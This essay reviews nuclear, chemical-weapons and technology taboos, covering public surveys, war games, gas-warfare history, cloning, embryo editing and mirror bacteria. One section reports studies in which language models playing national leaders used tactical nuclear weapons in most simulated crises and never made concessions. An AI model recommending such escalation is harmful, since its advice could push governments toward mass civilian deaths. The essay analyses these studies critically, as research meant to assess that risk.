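| Chemical weapons instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological weapons instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
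| Nuclear weapons instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 percent | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues call the number of deaths the strongest influence on support, and respondents rated it the most important feature. In these estimates, however, switching from conventional to nuclear weapons reduced approval more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount". The better chance of success offset only about a fifth of the approval lost by using a nuclear weapon. When people had to choose between a nuclear strike that would probably succeed and a non-nuclear one with a more moderate chance of success, they picked the non-nuclear one 76 percent of the time.

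This looks like an objection to the category of weapon, regardless of what a particular strike would do. But the study may not have held expected deaths constant, because "some" deaths from a nuclear bomb may sound like many more than "some" deaths from a conventional one. Going from "some" to "a massive amount" cut approval by 0.72 points for conventional strikes but only 0.30 for nuclear strikes. Perhaps people assumed that a nuclear strike would kill a great many whatever the description said, in which case part of their objection was to the deaths. Or perhaps they objected to the weapon and cared less about the number, as people with protected values often do. An experiment that gave exact figures would help to separate these explanations.

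Fear of retaliation might also explain the result, since China and Russia both have nuclear weapons. Respondents thought a counterattack was very likely whichever weapon the United States used, and slightly less likely after a nuclear strike than a biological one. Allison and colleagues take this as evidence that fear of retaliation did not cause the aversion. But they did not ask how bad respondents expected the counterattack to be, and a nuclear reply is far worse than a conventional one.

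The average respondent only "somewhat" disapproved of nuclear strikes, and Allison and colleagues conclude that the public does not rule out any weapon entirely. The strikes also offered a fairly small advantage. Most Americans value a better chance of destroying one factory much less than the lives of 40,000 of their soldiers, and the researchers accept that people might care more about success if the stakes were higher. These results are consistent with a norm that acts as a penalty, k in the repeated game, whose size differs from person to person. For most people the penalty outweighs a modest advantage, but many abandon the norm when the advantage grows.

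### How the question changes the answer

Slovic and colleagues asked respondents to choose again after adding a second nuclear option. Those who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million people could now choose one that would kill 100,000. Support for a nuclear strike of either size rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. The change came largely from 169 people who had preferred the ground war and now chose the smaller strike, which one of them described as "kind of like a bargain".

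Part of this is reasonable, since a person can consistently accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million. But the other half of the respondents saw the smaller strike first and the larger one second. They ended up with the same three options, yet only 32.2 percent of them chose a nuclear strike, so the order made a difference of nearly eight percentage points. Comparing the strikes also led 59 people across the two groups to give up on bombing altogether.

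Adding non-nuclear choices lowers support for nuclear use. In Schwartz's Iranian scenario, support was lower when the alternative was withdrawal than when it was more fighting. Allison and colleagues think their longer list of weapons is one reason they found less support for nuclear use than earlier studies did. An adviser who draws up a president's options can influence the decision in the same way, perhaps without meaning to.

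All of these surveys face a deeper objection, which is that a taboo in the strict sense forbids even weighing the act, while a survey has to describe the strike, list its benefits and ask for a choice. Respondents also don't risk their standing with colleagues, because the researcher raises the option and they answer in private. In the Iranian scenario, they even read in a mock news article that American leaders are considering the strike, which suggests that considering it is respectable.

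This is a good reason not to use surveys to estimate how often people would think of a nuclear strike unprompted. Researchers could find that out by describing the war and asking people to write what they would do, without listing options.

The objection only partly rescues the taboo. Most people would refuse to sell a child even if a researcher named a price. A prohibition that half the public abandons as soon as someone asks about it would give little protection in a crisis, when somebody probably will ask. Eisenhower and Nixon both raised the option. Surveys can show how people respond once someone has raised it and they need a reason to refuse other than that nobody discusses it.

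### Whether leaders choose as the public does

The public does not decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Tannenwald has told the survey researchers in reply that the taboo is "increasingly an elite phenomenon". Schwartz gives two reasons to think that the public's answers still matter. First, politicians pay attention to public opinion. In an experiment by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use military force when the public supported it. Second, elites respond to experiments much as other people do. Joshua Kertzer compared 162 results from studies that tested both groups, and in over 98 percent of them the change in the scenario moved both groups in the same direction.

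That comparison gives us reason to expect leaders to be sensitive to military advantage, but we can't infer their level of support for a nuclear strike from a public survey. Suppose that a larger advantage raised support from 20 to 50 percent among the public but only from 2 to 10 percent among officials. Both groups would have moved in the same direction, but support among officials would still be low enough to be close to a taboo.

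The players in war games are closer than survey respondents to the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines declassified records of US government war games. Players argued against using nuclear weapons because it would damage the country's reputation, and in one game they cited "world revulsion toward the use of nuclear weapons". Like real officials, they also had to make their case in front of others, which survey respondents don't. But their arguments were about how other people would react, which is stronger evidence that they expected a penalty for nuclear use than that they personally thought it wrong.

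If Schwartz is right about public opinion, some of these players overestimated the penalty, at least among allies. He points out that leaders who learned of his findings might become less restrained. Restraint that depends on a mistaken belief about others can disappear when someone corrects the mistake. But the players may have been right about the aftermath of a real attack. Other experiments Schwartz reviews found that vivid descriptions of a nuclear strike's effects on civilians reduce support, and such descriptions would be widespread after a real attack.

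Averages can also mislead when one person can decide to use nuclear weapons, as the American president can, because a norm that restrains most people may not restrain that person. Slovic and colleagues asked people about eight attitudes they associate with a wish to punish, including support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. More than 40 percent of those who held at least five of these attitudes backed a nuclear strike to save just 100 soldiers. Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to support a strike overall, but Republicans and Democrats with equally punitive attitudes supported one at nearly the same rate.

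### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed countries in 21 war games. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all three. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

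At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, all except the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. Claude used them in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate accidents. Since the totals include these accidents, some of the tactical use may have been accidental too.

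In their written reasoning, the models mostly treated tactical nuclear weapons as one more instrument. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception because it repeatedly specified that its strikes should hit military targets and avoid cities. In Goddard and Larkin's terms, this resembles protecting civilians more than observing a taboo.

Payne offers two interpretations of the games. The first is that the human taboo depends partly on fear and horror, which models do not feel, so they learn the strategic arguments about nuclear weapons without the revulsion. Their training text includes many Cold War writings that treat small nuclear weapons as usable. The second is that the human taboo is weaker than it looks. The record covers only eighty years, and no great-power crisis in that time ended in nuclear use, so perhaps no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break the taboo. This may be true, but the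 games are poor evidence for it, because they do not show that models under pressure behave as human leaders would.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the scenarios cover only a small sample of possible crises. The scoring is a further limitation. After each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough won outright. The rules subtracted the forces each side lost but included no penalty for angering allies or horrifying the public. The models therefore had a strong incentive to break the norm and faced almost no penalty for doing so. The results show that these models had no refusal strong enough to override such incentives, but not how they would advise a government that faced the usual consequences.

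In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead of having them play a game, and found much less nuclear use. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios. For each one, eight models recommended one of five actions for a named country, ranging from no escalation to a nuclear strike. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models, and nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended an actual strike most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

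The gap between 1.9 and 95 percent is smaller than it looks, because one figure counts answers and the other counts games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or some 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include nuclear use. To reach 95 percent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 percent. Decisions in a crisis are not independent, but the arithmetic shows how a low rate of recommending nuclear use can make it likely at some point in a long confrontation. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring, the deadlines, an opponent who retaliates, or differences between the models.

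The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, the rate rose when the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. Some models, like the human respondents, therefore changed their answers when the question presented a nuclear option.

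*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examined whether cultural associations in a model's training text could strengthen its restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. This fits Payne's suggestion that what people have written about nuclear weapons shapes how models treat them, since Japanese writing on the subject comes from the only country that has suffered a nuclear attack. But this restraint falls far short of a taboo, because it weakens when the user switches to English.

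## The chemical-weapons taboo and what its violations did to it

Governments banned the use of poison gas in war a century ago. Several have used it since, but nearly all still say they accept the ban. The political scientist Richard Price, who wrote a well-known history of the taboo, argues that it arose more from accident and politics than from the nature of gas, and that violations have sometimes strengthened it.

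### How gas became a category of its own

Soldiers of the First World War disagreed about whether gas was the cruelest weapon they faced. Wilfred Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est" describes a man choking on gas, but the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* find tanks more horrifying. The strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who had survived a gas attack, later recommended gas as more humane than conventional weapons. Price (2013) uses these examples in *The World's Red Line* to argue that the horror of gas alone cannot explain why governments singled it out.

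*A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price, 1995) takes its method from the philosophers Friedrich Nietzsche and Michel Foucault. A genealogy looks for the accidents and power struggles behind a moral rule that people now take for granted.

The first accident in the taboo's history was the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* says that Russia, still largely agrarian, convened the conference because it feared what industry would do to armaments. The delegates failed to limit armaments but agreed not to use projectiles designed to spread asphyxiating gas. No army had developed such shells, so no country had to give them up. The American delegation still rejected the ban, and did so again at the second Hague conference in 1907.

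Banning a weapon in advance doesn't guarantee the ban will last. BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement* recounts that the delegates of 1899 also banned explosives launched from balloons, yet bombing from the air later became routine. Gas nearly became routine too. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which arguably complied with the wording of the ban on gas projectiles. Germany claimed that this was no crueler than shattering men with artillery. Britain and France responded with gas of their own, though France forbade shells filled with phosgene, a more toxic gas, until February 1916, when the battle of Verdun looked critical.

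After the war, a publicity campaign in favor of gas helped revive the ban by frightening people into demanding it. Chemical companies in the United States and Britain wanted tariffs, and the gas-warfare departments wanted to survive, so both exaggerated the danger of gas. In March 1921 the *New York Times*, relying on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, ran a headline saying that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. By 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society was complaining that hysteria and propaganda had caused the feeling against gas.

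At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosives and banning its use only against cities and other groups of civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, pushed through a complete ban instead. The other delegates accepted it partly because it seemed only to repeat the Hague declaration and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect, because France objected to its rules on submarines, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

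Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that governments would probably not have agreed on these bans without the 1899 declaration. Their one good piece of evidence comes from the Geneva conference on the arms trade, where delegates decided that they had no authority to create a new rule on gas and so presented the protocol as restating an old one. Their broader claim is harder to check, because governments that feared gas attacks on their cities might have reached a ban another way. The much older rule against poison, which the Hague delegates had renewed without debate, offered another precedent.

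The Hague declaration bound its members only in wars with one another. Joining such agreements was one way for a country to count as "civilized", so a European power that gassed another would disgrace itself. The rule gave much less protection to anyone outside the group.

In 1899 people feared gas as a future weapon of the powerful, but by the 1980s politicians were calling chemical weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb". Some Arab governments used this comparison against the great powers. They argued that if chemical arms were weapons of mass destruction, so were Israel's nuclear weapons, and that they would not give up their chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones. Price and Tannenwald point out that these governments were defending their right to own chemical weapons, not to use them.

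One possible payoff explanation, that strong states simply banned a weapon weak states could afford, fits the politics of the 1980s better than those of the 1920s. In the 1920s the United States led the effort to ban gas, although its own naval advisers warned that it would be giving up a material advantage.

### Why Britain and Germany did not use gas on each other

Italy's use of gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s led some people to expect that armies would use it routinely in the next war. Britain, Germany and the United States all held gas during the Second World War but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Japan, however, used gas in China, and Germany used it to murder people in concentration camps.

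Fear of retaliation is the simplest explanation. Most countries had joined the Geneva Protocol on the condition that it would stop binding them toward anyone who broke it, and both sides warned that they would answer gas with gas. Price accepts that this fear largely restrained Hitler. However, fear of retaliation didn't stop either side from bombing the other's cities, so we still need to explain why leaders feared retaliation with gas so much more than retaliation with conventional bombs.

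Price argues that the stigma had made gas a separate threshold, which leaders knew they would be crossing. The stigma had also kept armies from preparing to use gas. Legal restraints partly explain why Germany, for instance, gave chemical weapons a low priority. Conservative officers often resist new weapons, and new weapons are often awkward to supply, but these problems rarely keep armies from ever using them.

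Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) offers a third explanation, the organizational culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight a war. Legro compared the limit on gas with two others that Britain and Germany observed at first, on submarine attacks against merchant ships and on bombing cities.

| Limit | Service whose culture favored breaking it | What happened between Britain and Germany |
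| --- | --- | --- |
| Use of gas | Neither country's army | The limit held throughout the war |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | German navy | The limit failed within months, and Germany escalated first |
| Bombing of cities | British air force | The limit failed in 1940, and on Legro's reading Britain escalated first |

Neither fear of retaliation nor stigma fits the comparison well. Retaliatory bombing threatened cities at least as much as retaliatory gas attacks threatened armies, yet the limit on bombing failed. The limit on submarine warfare failed too, although Germany had accepted a treaty on it in 1936 and the sinking of passenger ships had caused outrage in the First World War. Military culture fits all three outcomes, though three limits and two countries are a small sample. Culture also isn't independent of the stigma, because officers who expected never to be allowed to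 use gas had little reason to build their plans around it. Legro's account better explains which limits held, while Price's helps explain why so few officers were attached to gas.

### Whether gas was worth using

If armies gave up gas because it was of little use, the ban is the kind of easy treaty that Downs and colleagues warned about. Gas depends on the wind and is a burden to supply, and disciplined troops with masks can protect themselves from it.

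Price and Tannenwald reply that military planners judged gas useful on many occasions. They think it would have been enormously useful at Dunkirk and on D-Day, when troops were crowded onto beaches. Their best example is the war in the Pacific, where Japanese soldiers defended islands from caves and tunnels. American tests found that gas would be effective against them, and Brigadier General Alden Waitt called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". Price and Tannenwald add that the United States had no reason to fear retaliation from Japan. But until Germany surrendered in May 1945, American leaders had reason to worry that using gas in the Pacific would lead Germany to use it in Europe.

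This evidence shows that gas had some military value, but not that the taboo withstood a very strong temptation to use it. Price himself says that military assessments of gas contradicted one another, and the United States could win in the Pacific without gas, though with heavy loss of life.

The restraint was also weakening by the end of the war. President Roosevelt, who had firmly opposed using gas, died in April 1945, and Truman did not seem to share his feelings about it. That year General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) uses Marshall's case to argue that a weapons taboo can lose its hold on a leader when it conflicts with another norm. An obvious candidate is a commander's duty to protect his own soldiers, which most wars will make pressing.

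Price admits that timing helped. He asks whether the United States would have used gas if the island campaign had lasted another year or two, and whether Britain would have used it against a German invasion. Neither situation arose, and the fact that gas had not been used later became an argument against using it. At a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible because even Hitler had not used them, though nobody present knew why he hadn't.

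### From Ethiopia to the Chemical Weapons Convention

Italy used mustard gas during its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, even though it had joined the Geneva Protocol. Its aircraft sprayed the gas on soldiers and villagers who had little protection and could not retaliate with gas of their own. Italy at first denied this and later called it a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Before the invasion, an Italian newspaper had argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilized nation. The League of Nations imposed sanctions over the invasion itself, but it excluded oil and lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won.

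Other governments reacted more strongly when Europeans might be the victims. In 1936, after reports of tear gas in the Spanish Civil War, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and warn of grave consequences if either side used gas. Reports that Japan was using gas in China drew little response. This fits Price's argument that the taboo protected "civilized" countries first.

Iraq used mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and tabun in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988. In March 1988 it gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands of civilians. Iraq admitted using chemical weapons only in the last year of the war, when its leaders said they supported the general rule against them but had a right to defend their territory. Foreign Minister Tariq Aziz told Western critics that they saw the matter differently because they lived on "a civilized continent".

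Germany argued in 1915 that gas was humane. US Senator David Reed made the same argument in the 1920s, telling the Senate that the Geneva Protocol would force Americans to blow up and bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded for an hour. Iraq did not make this argument, and Price and Tannenwald reasonably take its disappearance as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. The reaction to Iraq's gas attacks was nevertheless weak, and the Reagan administration largely played the attacks down.

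Governments responded more strongly after the war. A 2018 article in The Conversation credits horror at Halabja with spurring them to complete the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. The Geneva Protocol had banned only the use of chemical weapons, and many members had reserved the right to retaliate with them. The convention also bans making, holding and transferring them. Members must declare and destroy their stocks and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which now has 193 member states.

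Many of the chemicals involved have peaceful uses, so the convention judges them by their intended use rather than just listing forbidden substances. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps a type and amount suited to that purpose. Chlorine kept to purify a town's water is allowed, for example, but it becomes a weapon if an army puts it in a bomb. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, calls this rule the General Purpose Criterion. Experts at the League of Nations had worked out the idea by the early 1930s.

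### Syria and Salisbury

In August 2013 a sarin attack on suburbs of Damascus killed about 1,400 people, according to Price's figure. The Syrian government and its opponents each denied responsibility. The United States threatened to strike Syria, then agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its declared stocks. By then, some 100,000 people had died in the war from other causes, and no outside government had seriously considered intervening in response.

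That October, Price argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the attack was strengthening the taboo. Both sides denied responsibility, which implied that no government could admit to using chemical weapons and still expect respect. The outcry was far louder than it had been over Iraq's use of them, and only six states remained outside the convention. Other governments were not rushing to follow Syria's example.

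But Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and a chlorine attack on Douma a year later killed 43. The government denied both. The United States fired cruise missiles at Syria after the first attack and struck again with Britain and France after the second. OPCW members also gave the organization the power to name those responsible for attacks in Syria, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These penalties were much harsher than any Iraq had faced in the 1980s, but they came after the attacks, and Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect Syria.

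In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English town of Salisbury with a Novichok agent, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. The poison also injured his daughter and a police officer, and a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. More than 20 countries together expelled over 100 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to its list of controlled chemicals. But in August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a Novichok agent, and Russia again denied responsibility. If Russia was behind both attacks, as Western governments believe, the expulsions did not deter it.

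### Tear gas in Ukraine

The allegations from Ukraine mainly concern tear gas, which police may use but which the convention bans as a method of warfare. Ukraine says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions filled with tear gas or other toxic chemicals. About 3,000 of these left soldiers needing medical care, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). Western intelligence services found that Russian troops used tear gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shot at them in the open, according to Reuters in Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

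In September 2024 a drone dropped a grenade into a Ukrainian trench. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed that samples from the scene contained CS, a common tear gas, and the organization said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards. In November 2026 Ukraine sent OPCW members the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The finding that Russia was responsible is Ukraine's own. It relies partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, and Russia's envoy called the video a fabrication.

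On November 25, officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW's own procedures to be used to identify the perpetrators. Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect in a related series of attacks, according to *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026).

In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War. The Kremlin called the charge baseless. In July 2026 Russia told the OPCW that it had found smoke grenades containing chloropicrin at Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region, according to the Russian government newspaper's article *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026).

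The United States openly used tear gas in Vietnam and maintained that this was not chemical warfare. Russia could hardly make the same argument about Ukraine, because the Chemical Weapons Convention now forbids using tear gas as a method of warfare. Russia has instead denied using it. But in May 2023 a Kremlin-backed news channel reported that Russian forces were using tear gas grenades on Ukrainian troops, which suggests that its journalists saw little shame in it.

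### Whether violations have strengthened the taboo

Price relies on the constructivist idea that a norm can remain valid when someone breaks it, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond. He draws a comparison with torture, noting that many people think the Bush administration did greater damage to that taboo because other governments might be more willing to follow its example. No government has made a comparable public case for nerve gas.

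Price's claim is hard to disprove, however. The strong reaction to Syria counts as evidence that the taboo was growing stronger, but the weak reaction to Iraq was followed by the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which greatly strengthened it. If either reaction can lead to a stronger norm, the reaction alone is weak evidence of whether the norm is getting stronger. Price was also writing only weeks after Syria agreed to disarm, before the attacks of 2017 and 2018.

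Denial acknowledges the norm, but it also lowers the penalty a state can expect for breaking it, an effect Price gives too little weight. In the earlier example of the repeated game, a penalty of 6 raised the largest temptation a state could resist from 21 to 27. If a state expects its denials to prevent punishment two times in three, the expected penalty falls to 2 and the largest temptation it could resist falls to 23. Giving the OPCW the power to identify attackers may therefore do more for restraint than another round of condemnation, provided that governments then punish the states it names.

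After the Salisbury attack, an article in The Conversation raised the opposite worry, that chemical attacks could become a normal part of war and lose their stigma. The thousands of tear-gas attacks in Ukraine come closest to that, if Ukraine's count is even roughly right. So far the taboo seems to have weakened most for less deadly chemicals and for attacks on individuals. Syria is the exception, because its government repeatedly used lethal agents on civilians.

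Deterrence still seems to affect where violations happen. In 1996 Price and Tannenwald accepted that every use of chemical weapons since the First World War had been against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind, and the victims in Syria and Salisbury could not either. Many other governments have fought such enemies without using gas, and the stigma helps to explain why. But it has protected people least when the attacker expected little punishment and the victims could not retaliate.

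## Prohibitions on making a technology, not only on using it

The nuclear taboo forbids only use, but a norm against making a technology has to work earlier, when there is less evidence and usually nobody has been hurt. When Syrian forces used sarin, investigators could examine bodies, blood samples and weapon fragments. If the forces had made the sarin and kept it in a bunker, other governments might never have found out.

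### Why a ban on making is harder to keep

Making a technology is gradual, while its use can be a single public event, such as the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. A laboratory developing a forbidden organism takes hundreds of small steps, most of which are also part of permitted work. A colleague uneasy about one step can easily decide to wait for the next before objecting.

The maker can also defend the work as research, often truthfully. A laboratory that tests vaccines against anthrax needs anthrax. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by restricting chemicals according to their intended purpose, but early in a project there may be no outward evidence of that purpose.

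A technology may also have no victims yet. Campaigners against land mines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs, and campaigners against nuclear weapons could point to Hiroshima and fallout. People who oppose a technology nobody has built, such as those who now want to prohibit superintelligence, have to rely on forecasts.

A ban on making a technology has the advantage of guarding against sudden temptations. A president who is losing a war can order the use of an existing weapon the same day, but if the weapon would take ten years to develop, the war will probably be over first. Not having the technology works much like refusing to look in the envelope game, except that it doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind. A weapon that doesn't exist also has no manufacturers, trained units or investors to lobby for it.

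### Maas's list of technologies that people left alone

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the law site Verfassungsblog, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collects dozens of cases and argues that people hold back from promising technologies more often than we tend to think. Some of his cases are long delays, and others are projects that somebody proposed or started and then dropped. Edward Teller, for example, planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. The reasons for holding back vary widely, and few are moral.

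| Reason for holding back | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody saw the opportunity | People wove cloth for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733 |
| Doubt about the law | English investors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing that Parliament had banned them |
| Taste | American drivers came to see gasoline cars as more masculine than electric ones |
| Government decree | Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years |
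| Rivalry within a government | Infighting delayed India's nuclear weapons program |
| Investment in something else | Early money and attention went to symbolic AI, which may have set neural networks back by decades |
| Treaties | The United States ended its Vietnam-era weather control programs |
| Cost and danger | Engineers gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft |

Much of this is the easy restraint that Downs and colleagues warned about. An army with thousands of ordinary hydrogen bombs had little use for Teller's. Other technologies on the list were only postponed. Electric cars came back, and neural networks are the basis of today's AI. The United States cancelled its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 1964, but Russia announced in October 2025 that it had flown one of its own.

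Maas accepts that in some cases people thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and he finds genuine concern about risk, treaties, standing or public pressure in only "a few cases". He also warns that historians can underestimate restraint, because they miss many unbuilt technologies, which end up as footnotes, and assume that the rest could never have worked. Both warnings are reasonable. His list of unbuilt technologies shows that technologies are not inevitable, but we can't use it to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because nobody has made a matching list of the dangerous technologies that people built.

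The strongest examples come from nuclear weapons, where states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 programs and abandoned most of them. Many of these governments clearly wanted the weapon at some point. But a number of them had American protection and came under American pressure, so incentives can also explain a good part of their restraint.

### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings, and many countries later outlawed human cloning. A company called Clonaid, founded by a religious sect, claimed a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence, and no case has been confirmed since.

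Almost everyone accepts the norm against cloning people, including the scientists who clone animals, and they have given up very little by following it. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, so a doctor who tried the same method on women would have caused many miscarriages and probably the birth of some very sick children. The likely customers were a few infertile couples and some parents who hoped to replace a child who had died, but a clone would have been a different person from the child they lost.

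People use cloning where it is useful. Breeders clone cattle and polo horses, and pet owners pay for copies of their dogs. Scientists also wanted to clone human embryos as a source of stem cells. Negotiations at the United Nations for a treaty against reproductive cloning failed because the United States and others insisted that it also ban cloning for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. American scientists obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013.

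The technique is nearly the same in each of these uses, but the strict prohibition survived only for the one that hardly anyone wanted. That suggests it lasted largely because there was little to gain by breaking it. People also seem to find the idea of a cloned child repugnant in itself, but we can't tell how much that repugnance would restrain them if the benefits rose, because that hasn't happened. Chinese scientists announced two cloned monkeys in 2018, but they had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get them. The norm will face a serious test only if cloning a person becomes safe and somebody finds a good reason to do it.

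### Heritable genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes changes every cell of the resulting child, including its eggs or sperm, so the changes can pass to the next generation. An international summit of scientists said in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Many countries already prohibited doing so.

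In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors already had a reliable way to keep the virus from passing to a child, so the edit exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little benefit. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the work, his university dismissed him, and a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

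The reaction suggests that the norm was strong, because it was fast and came from He's own colleagues and even from the government that might have been proudest of him. His conduct is harder to interpret. He kept the work quiet, and the court found that he had used forged ethics documents, so he knew that others would object. Yet he then presented the births at a scientific conference and said he was proud, which a state that had used nerve gas would not do. The profession punished the breach well but did much less to prevent it. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised him against them, but nobody raised a public alarm.

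Most families lose little by forgoing embryo editing, because screening embryos can usually prevent the same inherited diseases. If both parents carry one copy of a recessive disease gene, on average three in four of their embryos won't have the disease, and a clinic can pick one of those. Editing has an advantage over screening mainly for the rare couples whose embryos would all be affected.

That may be changing. Newer tools make more precise edits, and some geneticists think editing several genes at once could eventually lower the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced nearly $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. The New York startup Origin Genomics is testing ways to repair defective genes, and its founder, Cathy Tie, hopes to show that the benefits for embryos outweigh the risks (Stein,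 *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026).

These companies are challenging the norm openly, and its wording helps them. In 2015 scientists mostly said "not yet", and gave safety as a main reason. A company that solves the safety problem can claim to have met that condition, though this would not persuade someone who thinks it wrong to choose the genes of future generations. In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which also leaves open what should happen when it ends. American companies also face a legal barrier for now. Since 2015 Congress has stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it has to renew that measure every year.

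This is the one biological case where benefits have begun to rise while the norm is in force. The norm has held so far in that nobody has publicly followed He Jiankui, but investors and scientists now discuss the option without losing their careers.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, which are mirror images like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

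In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned of this danger in the journal *Science* and called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless someone could show that they would be safe. Kate Adamala, one of the main organizers, had been working toward a mirror cell herself but gave up the project. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), from the research institute RAND, estimates that scientists might be able to build a mirror cell in 10 to 30 years.

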